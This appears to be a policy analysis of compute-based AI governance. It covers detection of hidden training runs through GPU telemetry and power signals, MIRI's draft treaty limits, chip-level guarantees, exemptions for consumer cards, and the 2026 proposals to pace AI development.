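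The third option is to limit what people compute. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify such a limit, in which a data center records every job, inspectors rerun a sample to check the records, and the center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The records would have to be nearly complete. In a year, 1,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations at their peak 16-bit speed, so their owner would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time to rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ operations.

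| Basis of the rule | Gamer | Weather center | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Can buy nearly any card | Needs permission for most data-center GPUs, but for few ordinary processors | Needs permission |
| Cluster | Unaffected | Depends on the size limit | Needs permission for any large cluster |
| Use | Unaffected | Can run any simulation, but may have to prove that it is one | Needs permission for large training runs |

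### Telling AI work from other work

Enforcing a rule based on use requires a way to recognize training without reading everyone's code and data. Training leaves physical traces, including in energy use. Training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as only running the model on it, because each training step includes backward calculations.

NVIDIA's GPUs already report power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. Of those runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or idle cards. For each 30-second window, their program judged whether the GPU was training, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training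 and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

That second error rate would cause many false alarms at a scientific center. Suppose 1% of the center's 10,000 windows are training. The program would catch 99 of those 100 windows and also flag about 300 of the other 9,900, so three out of four alarms would be false. Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by watching each job for longer, unless the program kept misclassifying the same simulation. Only 65 of the runs were scientific, and the 3.06% includes AI inference, so the rate for simulations alone could be quite different.

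The owner of a GPU might also falsify its readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, they separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the program updates the model's parameters, because this step mostly waits for memory. An inspector could hardly attach a sensor to every card in a large data center.

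A meter on the whole building would be more practical. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. That would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, though combining a day's windows cut this to about one in a thousand days.

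However, the meter detects a rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that repetitive programs other than training could set it off. A weather model also alternates between calculating and exchanging data, so it might look like training if each step took about a second. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a real data center.

Disguising training makes it harder to detect but usually makes it much slower or requires much more computation. In the hardest cases, Rahman and Tajdari caught between 43% and 87% of training disguised using knowledge of an earlier version of their program. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The best disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations went undetected for a full day in 13% of runs, and in a small experiment, training with it took almost twice as much computation to produce an equally good model. The extra time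 and computation would discourage a company more than a government that badly wanted a secret model.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty combines all three kinds of rule. Inspectors would track AI chips, gather the larger clusters into monitored sites and check what the chips were doing.

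The treaty limits the total computation used to train a model:

| Training computation | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week on 16 H100s |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Pluralis-8B (3.1 × 10²²), Covenant-72B (about 5 × 10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴), GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

The treaty would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting a limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models, so AI companies might go on buying chips to run them. The treaty would not necessarily free much factory capacity for phone and gaming chips.

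The limit for clusters is 16 H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a group under the cluster limit would need a long time to break the training ban.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft rates an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the cluster limit equals 48 to 160 home computers. With the best gaming cards, reaching the limit would take 80 RTX 5090s measured by 16-bit speed, or 38 measured by TPP. No household has that many, but an internet café might, so the treaty would have to specify how fast the links between computers must be for them to count as a cluster.

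### Scientific clusters under the draft

The treaty would affect universities much more than gamers. MIRI compares 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored site, even if it ran only simulations. There must be few enough sites to inspect, so many laboratories would probably have to move their chips to a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

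The treaty permits narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, and its technical body could approve specialized training runs. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, according to Sastry and colleagues, so the ban would not have stopped it. But a run above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and, under supervision, the data. A hospital might hesitate to show them patient records. A site that could not prove its chips were doing only permitted work would have to close, so false alarms like those in the detection experiments could have serious consequences for scientists.

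The treaty's restrictions on research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and into ways to manufacture them, are less selective. AI chips, gaming cards and phone processors depend on many of the same manufacturing methods, so a strict reading would slow progress in all of them. Under a narrow reading, manufacturers could develop a better process for phones and later use it for AI chips.

### Consumer cards and chip-level guarantees

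Some researchers propose building the controls into the chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a small secure processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that can prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. It could allow simulations but block large training runs that lack a permit. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining was a weaker control of this kind, and it failed easily.

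Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on these guarantees, argue that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. Companies and governments would have trouble hiding a large cluster of gaming cards from inspectors and intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that there are enough cards for a useful stockpile, and anyone who bought a large share of them would attract attention. If necessary, officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

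Sastry and colleagues are less confident, because they see no basic technical reason why someone could not train a model on many linked gaming cards, and they think a determined group might accept the loss of speed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought China could collect a large stockpile of cards, which weakens the argument that there are too few cards but not the argument that other countries would notice. Governments could rely on the second argument only if they were willing to act on what they noticed.

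Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could still adapt and run models on a few gaming cards. They expect little harm from this if developers keep the parameters of powerful models secure. Open models do not meet that condition, and some are fairly capable and fit on one gaming card. Aarne and Petrie still oppose controls on new consumer cards, because nobody could realistically recall the millions already sold. They suggest a milder measure, a small tax on features such as fast networking, to encourage manufacturers to sell cards that are hard to link together. Gamers would lose little, but a laboratory that builds a cheap cluster from gaming cards would pay more.

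### Calls to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It contains no limits on chips or computing power, so its effect on other computing would depend on which tools governments chose.

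Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signers, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside each leading AI company with the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic countries, and then the whole world, to coordinate on the pace of progress. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training."

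In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could become longer.

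These rules would apply to a few companies, and mainly to their AI research. Gamers and weather centers would not need permission. The evaluators could also ask what a job was for instead of guessing from its power use. This makes Amodei's plan the most selective of the proposals, but the plan depends on every relevant company taking part. It also does not restrict chip purchases, so companies could accumulate a hardware overhang during a long wait.

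Amodei wants to keep US export controls on China as well, and those do affect other users, including Chinese universities.

### Better algorithms and aging definitions

Any fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as MIRI's treaty would allow. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed for the same result falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a model as capable as Grok 4 would fit within the treaty's limit in less than three years. If the computation needed fell only threefold each year, it would take almost six. The treaty restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason, but such research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

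Sastry and colleagues, and Aarne and Petrie, reply that better algorithms also help the companies with the most chips, so those companies would still have the most capable models. Governments could then supervise these companies and use their models to defend against weaker ones. This answer is reasonable if the aim is to manage the leading companies, but it does not help MIRI, which wants to keep everyone's models below a fixed level of ability.

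Definitions of hardware also become outdated. Gaming cards became about 130 times as fast at neural-network arithmetic between 2010 and 2025, or roughly five times as fast every five years. If that continues, 16 H100-equivalents will equal only 10 to 32 home computers in the early 2030s. Chip makers keep adding AI circuits to ordinary processors, and a company could design a chip to score just below any published limit, as NVIDIA did with the H20.

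Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least once a year. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body could change most definitions unless the United States or China objected, and its director could change key limits for up to 30 days in an emergency.

Even if the treaty's members reviewed the limits often, they would have reason to raise the cluster limit as home computers get faster and to lower it as algorithms improve. If they lowered the threshold for banned training tenfold, to 10²³ operations, and wanted a cluster at the limit to need two years to reach it, they would have to lower the cluster limit to 1.6 H100s. That equals the computing power of 5 to 16 of today's home computers, or one to three home computers in the early 2030s.
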